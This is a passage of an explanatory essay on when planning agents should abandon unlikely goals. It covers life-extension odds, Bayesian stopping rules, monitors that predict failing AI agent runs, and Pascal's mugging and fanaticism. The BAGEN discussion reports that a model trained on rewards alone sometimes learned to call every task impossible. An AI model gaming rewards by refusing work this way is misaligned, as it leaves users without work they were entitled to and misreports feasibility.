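The two sides are partly answering different questions. In an abstract quoted by AFAR (2024), an American organisation that funds research on ageing, Olshansky and colleagues conclude that radical life extension is implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". Andrade and colleagues say that their results are not evidence for or against a biological limit. More than half of the slowdown they forecast comes from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy. This is almost no evidence about whether a treatment for ageing is possible. The forecasts are therefore strong evidence about how long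 people will live without such a treatment, but much weaker evidence about whether one will arrive.

The advocates are right about that, but they have little evidence of success. Fight Aging! itself accepts that the new treatments have not yet widely reached patients and that nobody knows how well the first ones will work. The 40-year-old also needs much more than slower ageing. Even if a treatment halved the yearly risk of death at 110, from one in two to one in four, the chance of surviving another 890 years would be only about 10⁻¹¹¹.

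The 1 per cent is therefore a guess, and an agent might reasonably use a figure ten times higher or lower. With 10 per cent, the chance of reaching 1,000 is about 6 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent it is about 0.06 per cent. The chance of reaching 1,000 falls below one in a million only if the agent puts the chance of stopping ageing in time below about one in 600,000, and nobody has evidence strong enough to justify that.

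### What a million years would take

Stopping ageing is not nearly enough for someone to live a million years. At a yearly risk of death of one in 2,000, the chance of surviving that long is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Multiplying by the 1 per cent chance of a treatment lowers this to about 10⁻²¹⁹.

To find the yearly risk r that would give an even chance, set the chance of surviving a million years to one half:

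$$(1-r)^{1{,}000{,}000} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad r \approx \frac{\ln 2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 7 \times 10^{-7}$$

The person's risk of dying would have to be no more than about 7 in 10 million each year, roughly 700 times lower than one in 2,000. The table shows how much the outcome depends on this risk.

| Yearly risk of death | Chance of 1,000 more years | Chance of a million more years |
|---|---|---|
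| 1 in 100 | 1 in 23,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.9% | 50% |

The risk would also have to stay that low for about 200 times as long as people have had writing. A single year with a 50% chance of death, perhaps during a war or after the treatment for ageing failed, would halve the person's chance of surviving that long, adding as much risk as all the other years combined.

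The agent still shouldn't report 10⁻²¹⁹, because that figure assumes that the yearly risk stays at one in 2,000. Future technology might make people much harder to kill. It might even let them survive accidents as copies, if copying a mind is possible and the copy counts as the same person. Let s be the chance that, once ageing has stopped, the risk falls to 7 in 10 million soon enough and stays there. The chance of reaching a million by this route is

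$$0.01 \times s \times 0.5$$

This is below one in a million if s is below one in 5,000. Data can't determine s, but one in 5,000 seems generous for a level of safety that no society has come close to and that would have to last a million years.

### What the agent should report

For a 40-year-old who keeps ageing, living to 1,000 is practically impossible. If the agent allows for a treatment that stops ageing, reaching 1,000 is only unlikely, and the judgement depends mainly on whether the treatment is developed within that person's lifetime. Living to a million is practically impossible even with the treatment, unless every other cause of death also becomes hundreds of times rarer and stays that way.

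The agent might therefore tell the 40-year-old that the chance of reaching 1,000 is "perhaps half a per cent, and mostly a guess", and that the chance of reaching a million is "probably below one in a million". Whether half a per cent is worth pursuing is a separate question. More years in good health would be a far more realistic goal. The agent should also say what would change its estimates. If a treatment stopped death rates from rising with age in a large group of people, the chance of reaching 1,000 would go up sharply. The million-year goal would still be out of reach until the risk of dying from other causes had also fallen.

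## Deciding how much effort to spend before stopping

An agent often can't prove that a goal is impossible, and it may still estimate some chance of success. It then has to decide how many times to try before giving up. It can calculate that limit from four numbers before the first attempt.

### When the next attempt is not worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the goal is achievable, which the agent estimates from limits, records and base rates as described earlier. Let h be the chance that a single attempt succeeds if the goal is achievable, V the value of success, and c the resources an attempt uses.

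Every failure is evidence that the goal is unachievable. If the goal is achievable, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − h)ⁿ. If it isn't, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the goal is achievable after n failures is

$$p_n = \frac{p(1-h)^n}{p(1-h)^n + 1 - p}$$

The next attempt succeeds with probability p_n h, so it returns p_n hV on average. The agent should stop as soon as that is less than the cost:

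$$p_n h V < c$$

Suppose a laboratory wants to grow a crystal of a new protein. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the protein can crystallise, and that if it can, one batch in ten will work. A crystal would be worth $100,000 and each batch costs $1,000. So p = 0.3, h = 0.1 and, in thousands of dollars, V = 100 and c = 1. A batch is worth its cost as long as p_n is above c/(hV), which is 10 per cent. The first batch has an expected return of $3,000, well above its cost. After 12 failures p_n is 10.8 per cent, and after 13 it is 9.8 per cent, so the laboratory should stop after 13 failures.

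The table compares that limit with some others. The expected gain is the average return minus the average cost, given that the laboratory stops once it has a crystal.

| Most batches allowed | Chance of a crystal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | $7,600 |
| 13 | 22% | $11,000 |
| 25 | 28% | $7,600 |
| 50 | 30% | −$8,100 |

After 13 failures, there is still almost a 10 per cent chance that the protein can crystallise, so the laboratory should report the goal as too expensive to pursue, not as practically impossible. Even the best limit produces many false aborts, because a protein that can crystallise still has a 25 per cent chance of failing in all of the first 13 batches.

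In general, the limit is the smallest n for which

$$(1-h)^n < \frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,(hV-c)}$$

Doubling the value of the crystal raises the limit only from 13 batches to 20, because p_n falls almost exponentially at that stage. Halving p to 15 per cent lowers the limit to 5. The agent should therefore estimate p more carefully than the value of success.

Some goals fail the test before the first attempt. If only one batch in fifty would work, so that h = 0.02, the first batch returns $600 on average and costs $1,000, and the laboratory should never start. If h is still 0.1 but p is one in a million, V has to be more than ten million times the cost of an attempt. That would be $10 billion for the crystal. (The next section deals with goals that really are worth that much.)

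### Why one attempt ahead is far enough to look

The rule compares the cost of one more attempt with the return from that attempt alone. An agent might worry that it will stop too early, just before a series of attempts that would have paid off together. This can't happen if h is constant. Suppose the agent has failed n times and plans up to k more attempts. Let R_j be the chance that it fails j more times and so needs the attempt after that. The expected gain from the whole plan is

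$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} R_j\,\bigl(p_{n+j}\,hV - c\bigr)$$

Each failure lowers the chance that the goal is achievable, so the brackets get smaller with each attempt. If the first bracket is negative, all the others are too, so no number of further attempts is worth making. The same argument works if h is fixed but unknown, because each failure is then also evidence that h is low.

Considering only the next attempt doesn't work if the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a lost key is in one of ten drawers, each equally likely. The key is worth $30 and opening a drawer costs $1 of somebody's time. The first drawer has a 3 per cent chance of containing the key, so opening it returns 90 cents on average, and an agent that looks only one drawer ahead would never start. But planning to search all ten returns $9 on average and costs $8.65,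 because the search ends early if the key turns up. Each empty drawer makes each remaining one more likely to hold the key. An agent that gets better with practice is in a similar position. In both cases, the agent should compare the total return with the total cost for plans of different lengths, and stop only if no length is worthwhile.

The opposite problem arises when an agent repeats an attempt without changing anything. If a server refuses a request because the agent lacks permission, the tenth identical request has almost no chance of succeeding, whatever h was for the first. The agent should count only attempts that could fail for different reasons.

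### Paying for a test first

An agent can sometimes test whether a goal is achievable without attempting it. The value of the test is how much it changes the agent's expected gain. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces this idea to Ronald Howard's information value theory, which deals with the economic benefit of reducing uncertainty.

Suppose a perfect test could show whether the protein can crystallise. There is a 30 per cent chance that it can, in which case the laboratory would continue until it had a crystal, at an average cost of $10,000, and gain $90,000. The expected gain with the test is therefore $27,000, before paying for the test, compared with $11,000 without it. This makes the test worth up to $16,000, the cost of 16 batches.

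A test can also make a goal worth pursuing. When only one batch in fifty works, the laboratory would not start without a test, so it would gain nothing. If it knew that the protein could crystallise, it would need 50 batches on average and gain $50,000. In this case, the test is worth up to $15,000.

Most real tests are imperfect. A planner that looks for a proof that no plan exists never rejects a solvable task, but it misses some unsolvable ones. Suppose a screening test for proteins works in the same way and detects 60 per cent of those that can't crystallise. If a protein passes, the chance that it can crystallise rises from 30 to 52 per cent, and the laboratory should allow 22 batches instead of 13. This test is worth about $7,000.

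A test is worthless if no result would change what the agent does, and worth very little if any result that would change it is very unlikely. When p is one in a million, even a perfect test for the $100,000 crystal is worth only 9 cents.

### When to stop thinking

Thinking also takes time and computation, so an agent can apply the same comparison to its own reasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 as rational metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) note in *Selecting Computations* that Russell and Wefald applied it to a program for the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

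*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for the computing. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and take whichever action currently looks best.

Suppose the laboratory could do another project worth $12,000 instead of the protein project, which it values at $11,000. It could first spend $500 on computer modelling, which has a 20 per cent chance of raising its estimate for the protein project to $20,000. Otherwise, the estimate will fall to $8,750. If the estimate rises, the laboratory will choose the protein project and gain an extra $8,000. The modelling therefore returns $1,600 on average and is worth doing. If the other project were worth $25,000, neither result would change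 the choice, and the modelling would waste $500. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, lists the two reasons not to compute: the time needed outweighs the gain, or the result can't change the choice.

Calculating the value of computation exactly usually takes too much computation to be practical, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021). A common approximation is to assume that the agent will act immediately after one more computation. But a planner may need to explore several steps before it finds anything that changes its choice, and the approximation gives each of those steps a value of zero. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* points out that a good reasoner may do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution but spends extra time on the metareasoning.

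*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) distinguishes three ways to limit a search: penalising each step, setting a fixed budget, or letting the agent stop only when it has proved that its answer is right. An agent whose goal may be impossible should avoid the third unless it knows that a proof exists, because it might otherwise search forever.

### Sharing time among searches that may never end

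An agent that doesn't know whether a plan exists can search for a plan and for a proof that there is none. Either search might go on forever, so the agent shouldn't wait for one to finish before starting the other. If it switches between them every minute, it gets an answer in about twice the time the quicker search would need alone. With ten searches, it takes about ten times as long as the quickest.

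Restarting can also help a search that makes random choices. Suppose a search finishes within a minute on half its runs and never finishes on the rest. An agent that starts it once and waits has an even chance of waiting forever, while one that restarts it every minute finishes within two minutes on average.

The difficulty is to choose when to restart without knowing how long a successful run takes. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that works for any search of this kind. The run lengths are

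$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

After every two runs of the same length, the agent does one that is twice as long. It spends about the same total time on each length, so it never spends too much on a wrong guess. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) explains that if the best possible schedule takes an average time of ℓ, this one takes at most on the order of ℓ log ℓ. The schedule can be slower than never restarting, for example if every run would need exactly the same time to finish. A strategy from 2022 avoids this problem.

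Other schedules are even simpler. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) uses the lengths 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) describes a schedule that picks each length t at random with probability proportional to 1/t².

All these guarantees assume that the search can succeed. If no plan exists, the schedule continues forever with longer and longer runs. The agent therefore still needs the stopping rule, which treats each run as an attempt with its own required effort and chance of success.

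### Monitors that stop AI agents

A current AI agent doesn't come with known values of p and h. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that estimate, while an agent is working, whether the run will fail. They can save a lot of money, because an agent may take a hundred steps and reread its growing record at each one. But most of these monitors predict only that a particular run will fail, which is weaker than saying that the task is impossible. (A later section covers tests that use tasks known to be impossible.)

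The simplest monitor is the agent itself. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five AI models, then replayed each run, pausing after every turn to ask the same model how much more of its budget it would need. The model had to give a range or answer "impossible". The tasks included solving Sokoban puzzles, answering questions that required several searches, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

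In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models' estimates of the remaining budget needed were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and that rate changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine what it costs to run. Even with these optimistic estimates, stopping each run the first time the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

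Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility on Sokoban from 25.5 per cent to about 90 per cent. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still estimated the required effort poorly, and more than half of its ranges missed the true figure even after further training. When Lin and colleagues trained it with rewards alone, it sometimes learned to answer "impossible" to everything.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to predict failure from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) instead of asking the model. The probe checks the run after each of the first six rounds and stops it if the predicted risk is above that round's threshold. In a crafting game, the probe was already informative after one round, when a monitor that used only the agent's visible behaviour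 was barely better than chance. That monitor became useful around the third or fourth round.

Repeated checks can wrongly stop more runs than a single check would. If two checks each let through 98 per cent of the runs that would succeed, the pair may let through only 96 per cent, because they can stop different runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the whole run and searched for the best way to divide the permitted errors among the six checks. With a target of keeping 90 per cent of successful runs, they saved between 25 and 60 per cent of all tokens across three small models and two kinds of task. In the best case, raising the target to 97 per cent reduced the savings from 60 to 32 per cent. If no set of thresholds met the target, the monitor stopped no runs.

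Strict targets also require a lot of data. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor keeps at least 99 per cent of successful runs requires at least 299 successful test runs, even if the monitor keeps all of them, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, built a monitor that needs no access to the agent's internals. They trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's three most recent actions and their results. The training data were excerpts from thousands of finished programming runs, each labelled with its run's final result. The monitor checks the run at step 5 and every third step after that. They set its threshold so that it would stop at most 5 per cent of a sample of successful runs.

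That threshold did not transfer well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the monitor stopped only 1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs. On SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, it stopped 27.8 per cent. Successful runs were longer on Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Anyone who sets a threshold on one kind of task should therefore check it again before using it on another.

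Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, also used only visible text, but gave their monitor a description of the task and the last eight steps. They trained it partly on intermediate progress, measured by how many tests already passed, out of those a correct repair should pass. The user sets the share of successful runs the monitor may stop, and the monitor catches as many failing runs as it can within that limit.

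### Trading false aborts against false continues

Each monitor can catch more failing runs if it also raises more false alarms. In this table, a false continue is any failing run that the monitor never stops, even if the task was achievable.

| Monitor and agent | False aborts | False continues | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2% of checks | 63% | 28% of tokens in failed runs |
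| Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Instant | 7% of checks | 42% | 64% of tokens in failed runs |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified | 1% | 95% | 4.5% of cost per solved task |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro | 28% | 57% | 24% of cost per solved task |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, strict | 5% | 69% | 20% of all tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, loose | 24% | 32% | 49% of all tokens |

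The savings are not directly comparable because each group measured them differently. The false-abort figures for Lin and colleagues are per check, and a run with many checks is more likely to be stopped by mistake.

Better prediction doesn't always save money. Liang and colleagues also asked large models to judge the same excerpts. On Verified, the 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44, but checking them with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, compared with 44 cents for the small monitor. Claude Opus 5 was the best of all the judges at telling failing runs from successful ones, yet on one set of tasks using it raised the cost per solved task by a third.

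Liang and colleagues give a simple condition for a monitor to pay for itself. Let g be the fraction of running costs that it saves, m its own cost as a fraction of running costs, and r the fraction of successful runs that it stops. The cost per solved task falls when

$$g > m + r$$

This condition is too lenient for most users, because it values a solved task at only what it usually costs to solve one. If a solved task is worth v times that cost, the monitor is worthwhile when

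$$g > m + vr$$

On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped so many good runs that it was worthwhile only if v was below about 1.6. On Verified it saved far less but rarely stopped a good run, so it was worthwhile for v up to about 5.5. A company whose software repairs are worth ten times their cost would have done better without the monitor in either setting, even though it lowered the cost per solved task in both.

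The same reasoning applies to choosing how strict to make a monitor. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. At the strict setting, a limit of 5 per cent, it saved as many tokens as 102 average runs use but stopped 16 runs that would have succeeded, so it saved about six runs' worth of tokens for each success lost. Relaxing the limit to 10 per cent saved another 38 runs' worth but lost 17 more successes, or about two runs' worth for each. A user who values a success at four runs' worth of tokens should therefore keep the strict setting.

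### Starting again after a stop

A run may be failing even though the task is achievable, so an agent that stops early can use the time saved to try again. According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), intervening in runs rescues some that would have failed but disrupts some that would have succeeded. Whether it helps overall depends more on the agent than on the accuracy of the predictions, and the same intervention can help one agent and harm another.

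Stopping runs early and restarting them can lose almost as many successes as it gains. At the loose setting, Wang and colleagues' monitor stopped 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. When the agent restarted from scratch, it solved 23 of the 114 but failed on 22 of the 80, so the overall success rate rose only from 66.6 to 66.8 per cent.

In the next test, the new run could inspect the changes that the stopped run had made to the code, and use or discard them. It did not inherit the stopped run's reasoning, which might have led it into the same mistake. This time the agent solved 33 of the 114 and failed on only 7 of the 80, so the success rate rose to 71.8 per cent. This used 44 per cent more tokens than running each task once.

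The monitor correctly predicted that 114 runs would fail, and at least 33 of these were therefore attempts at tasks the agent could do. An agent that reported "this task is impossible" whenever such a monitor predicted failure would often mislead its user. It should report that the current attempt is failing, and call the task impossible only if varied attempts have failed or it has other evidence.

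### Choosing which goals to practise

An agent that is still learning has a further reason to spend effort on a goal, because practice may make it more capable. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model that chose its own goals in a text game called Little-Zoo. The goals ranged from picking up an object to growing a plant, a plant-eating animal or a meat-eating one. To grow a lion, the agent needs water to obtain plants, plants to raise a plant-eater, and the plant-eater to feed the lion, so the goal is impossible if the scene contains no water. Eighty per cent of the goals were impossible for reasons like this, and only 0.1 per cent involved growing a meat-eater.

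An agent that chose goals at random would waste four-fifths of its practice. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to estimate C(g), the agent's current chance of achieving each goal g. It compares this with its own estimate from earlier in training:

$$\text{progress}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

The agent mostly practises goals on which it is making a lot of progress. It makes no progress on impossible goals, so it soon leaves them alone, just as it does with goals it has already mastered. Because the estimates come from a language model, a result on one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar descriptions, so the agent doesn't have to fail at each of thousands of impossible goals.

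Gaven and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 goals for 500,000 attempts. Of the methods that had no expert help, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90 per cent success in every category of achievable goal. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered the meat-eater goals. A third method learned faster than MAGELLAN because experts had sorted the goals and put all the impossible ones into a single group, which the method could discard almost at once.

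A lack of progress doesn't show that a goal is impossible, since an agent also makes no progress on a goal that is currently too hard. MAGELLAN placed a few achievable meat-eater goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. To limit such mistakes, the agent chose some of its goals at random, with the share falling from all of them to a fifth. This let it discover when a goal it had been ignoring had become achievable.

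## Hopeless goals with enormous payoffs

The stopping rule in the previous section compares the average return from another attempt with the value of the resources it would use. If success is valuable enough, the return is greater however small the chance of success is. An agent that follows the rule will then pursue goals that most people would call hopeless.

Suppose the 40-year-old who wants to live for a million years has a one in ten million chance of doing so, and every year of life has the same value. The chance is then worth a tenth of a year, so the person should be willing to give up about five weeks of life for it. For a billion years at the same odds, the person should be willing to give up 100 years, which is more than they have left.

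If the payoff is finite, the agent eventually gives up after repeated failures. In the protein example, each tenfold rise in the value of the crystal adds about 22 batches to the number the agent will try before giving up. If the payoff is infinite, the agent never stops.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, describes a series of choices that each look sensible and together lead to near-certain death. He based it on an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, against unbounded utility. (Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and it is unbounded if outcomes can always get better without limit.)

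Omega, a being that always keeps its word, makes the offers. The person starts with a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour and an 80 per cent chance of living for 10↑↑3 years, where 10↑↑n is again a tower of n tens. For one penny, Omega will add another ten to the tower and multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999. The person accepts, and Omega repeats the offer for free.

| Trades accepted | Chance of surviving the hour | Years of life for a survivor |
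|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10↑↑3 |
| 1 | 79.99992% | 10↑↑4 |
| 1 million | 29% | 10↑↑1,000,003 |
| 14 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 10↑↑14,000,003 |
| 2.3 billion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 10↑↑2,300,000,000 |

At the end, Omega offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. Most people would gladly pay, and would then have spent two cents to get back to where they started.

It is hard to say which trade the person should have refused. Each one lowers the remaining chance by a millionth and offers a life so much longer that the old one is negligible beside it. Diminishing returns do little to justify refusing. Even if utility grows only with the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade raises it from 10¹⁰ to 10↑↑3. If utility grows more slowly still, Omega can offer even longer lifespans. In Yudkowsky's example, the next offer replaces 10↑↑10 years with 10↑↑(10↑↑10) and lowers the remaining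 chance by only one part in ten billion.

### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to repay it with an enormous reward. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses a version in which the reward is a thousand quadrillion happy days. If the victim puts the chance that the stranger is honest at one in ten quadrillion, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and paying looks like a bargain. If the victim still refuses, the stranger can promise a larger reward.

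Pascal's mugging has the same structure as the Lifespan Dilemma, except that nobody states the probability of the payoff, as LessWrong's *Lifespan Dilemma* notes. The victim has to estimate it, and can therefore become more sceptical as the promises grow. That response doesn't work against Omega, because the Lifespan Dilemma specifies the odds.

### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that the problem affects every way of ranking gambles. In the paper's example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

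Any method of ranking such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- **Timidity:** For some payoffs, no increase in size can make up for a tiny fall in probability.
- **Recklessness:** The agent would give up any sure gain, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff.
- **Non-transitivity:** The agent can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

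The proof follows the devil's offers. If the agent isn't timid, for every ticket there is a better one that is slightly less likely to work. A chain of such tickets can bring the probability of success as close to zero as the devil likes. If preferences are transitive, the agent prefers the last ticket to the first, which makes it reckless.

Giving up transitivity is a poor choice for a planning agent. If the agent prefers each ticket to the one before but also prefers the first to the last, the devil can trade it through all the tickets and back to the first, charging a penny each time round. The agent also can't choose the best plan from a set in which every plan is worse than some other. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, so the main choice is between timidity and recklessness.

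### A ceiling on value

An agent can avoid recklessness by putting an upper limit on utility. Suppose that the utility of x more years is

$$u(x) = \frac{x}{x + 1000}$$

If a thousand years has a utility of one half and no lifespan has a utility above 1, an agent that maximises expected utility would accept six of the devil's swaps, which would give it a 99.4 per cent chance of living a million years. It would refuse the seventh because that swap would raise the utility of the payoff by less than a thousandth while lowering the probability by a thousandth.

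A ceiling also gives the agent a simple test for dropping a goal. If M is the most that any success can be worth, p the chance of success and c the cost of trying, the agent should drop the goal when

$$p < \frac{c}{M}$$

No promise can change this, because the size of the promised payoff isn't in the formula.

The drawback of a ceiling on utility is that the agent stops caring about differences near it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss with two possible bets. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent chooses the first bet to avoid risking an extra second of misery.

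A limit may be reasonable for one person's lifespan, but it is harder to defend when the payoff is other people's lives. As Kosonen points out, a limit implies that saving some large number of people for certain is better than saving any larger number with a probability of almost one. It can also make a decision depend on irrelevant facts. If total value is limited and distant galaxies are already full of happy people, helping the poorest people on Earth adds almost no value.

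Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity in general. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A modified raffle has the same chance of a win, but 99 per cent of wins save 10,000 people and the remaining 1 per cent save 999. This is clearly an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the rare one, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent may have to prefer the original raffle, even though every change looked like an improvement.

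### Ignoring very small chances

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early eighteenth century. An agent that follows it refuses to pay in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous but very unlikely reward.

The threshold is as arbitrary as the earlier ones from Buffon and Borel. According to Kosonen, Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The philosopher Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure.

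A threshold also does little to stop an agent from pursuing goals whose chances are just above it. Suppose an agent ignores chances below the threshold but otherwise maximises expected years of life. It keeps accepting the devil's swaps until the next one would take its chance below the threshold.

| Rule | Swaps accepted | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected years | all 50,000 | below 1 in 10²¹ |
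| Also ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 35,214 | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Also ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | 9,205 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Use the utility function above | 6 | 99.4% |

With either threshold, the person almost certainly dies that night. A threshold high enough to prevent this would make the agent ignore risks that matter.

Like the order of the shuffled cards, any outcome is very improbable if described in enough detail. An agent that ignored very improbable outcomes, and counted each way of spending ten happy years separately, would ignore them all and see no value in a 50 per cent chance of those years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This prevents the agent from discarding everything, but Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts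 as reckless as the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

A more practical problem arises when a risk is divided among many occasions. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about one in 100. If a person makes 10,000 journeys, the risk on each is about one in a million. An agent that ignores risks this small would never fasten a seat belt. The paper suggests adding up the risks and choosing a single policy for all the journeys.

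Risks can also be divided among people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If the shooter considers each person separately and ignores negligible risks, firing seems harmless.

Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that, within the range of probabilities it ignores, the agent will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds.

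### Doubting bigger promises more

Instead of changing how it values outcomes, an agent can assign lower probabilities to bigger promises. Let P(x) be the chance that a stranger who promises x happy days will deliver them. If P(x) is never more than k/x for some fixed number k, then

$$x \, P(x) \le k$$

The promise is never worth more than k days, so the stranger gains nothing by raising it.

Such a steep fall in probability is hard to justify. A common principle gives simpler claims higher probabilities, but "10↑↑10 days" is a simple claim about an enormous number. The size of a promised payoff can grow far faster than the length of its description, so this principle alone doesn't lower the probability fast enough.

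Another argument applies to promises that affect many people. If somebody has the power to decide the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position. An agent should therefore start with a probability of about 1/N that it has such power. This works against a mugger who threatens a huge population, but it doesn't directly apply to a promise of one very long life. It also makes the agent extremely hard to convince. Suppose a choice really would affect 10²⁰ people, and the agent finds evidence that is 10¹⁸ times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The agent would still think the claim was only about 1 per cent likely to be true.

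Some people reply to the mugger that paying might be just as likely to cause an enormous loss as an enormous gain, so the two possibilities cancel out. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that exact cancellation in every case would be suspiciously convenient. With payoffs this large, even a tiny imbalance would determine whether to pay.

### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that agents should pursue goals with a tiny chance of success if the payoff is large enough. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one life or on research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. When that chance is as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰, Wilkinson's own intuition favours the bed nets, but he argues that the research is still better.

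He gives little weight to the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about tiny chances, but it doesn't show that the reckless answer is right.

His stronger argument is that the alternatives are worse. An earlier draft, *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020), sets out a dilemma for anyone who rejects long shots. One option is to let the ranking of two gambles change when every payoff grows by the same factor. With the utility function above, an agent prefers an even chance of 30 years to ten years for certain, but prefers 10,000 years for certain to an even chance of 30,000. That seems acceptable for lifespans but wrong for the number of lives saved, because each life matters as much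 as the others.

The other option is to be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. An agent with a probability threshold may prefer a trivial gain whose probability is just above the threshold to an astronomical gain whose probability is just below it.

Recklessness has its own drawbacks. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units of utility if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average prize is infinite, so a reckless agent values the gamble above every prize it could win. After playing, it will want to give up whatever it won for another turn.

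The more serious problem for a planning agent is that it may never drop an impossible goal. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and must choose between building an excellent society and researching ways to achieve something of infinite value. The infinite goal is impossible, and the researchers become increasingly confident of this. But if any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite payoff, the civilisation will keep spending nearly everything on the research unless it becomes completely certain that the goal is impossible.

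The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it does best on average over many decisions. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles come up. Someone who had bought the devil's final ticket once a second since the Big Bang would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having won even once.

### Choosing a rule for a planning agent

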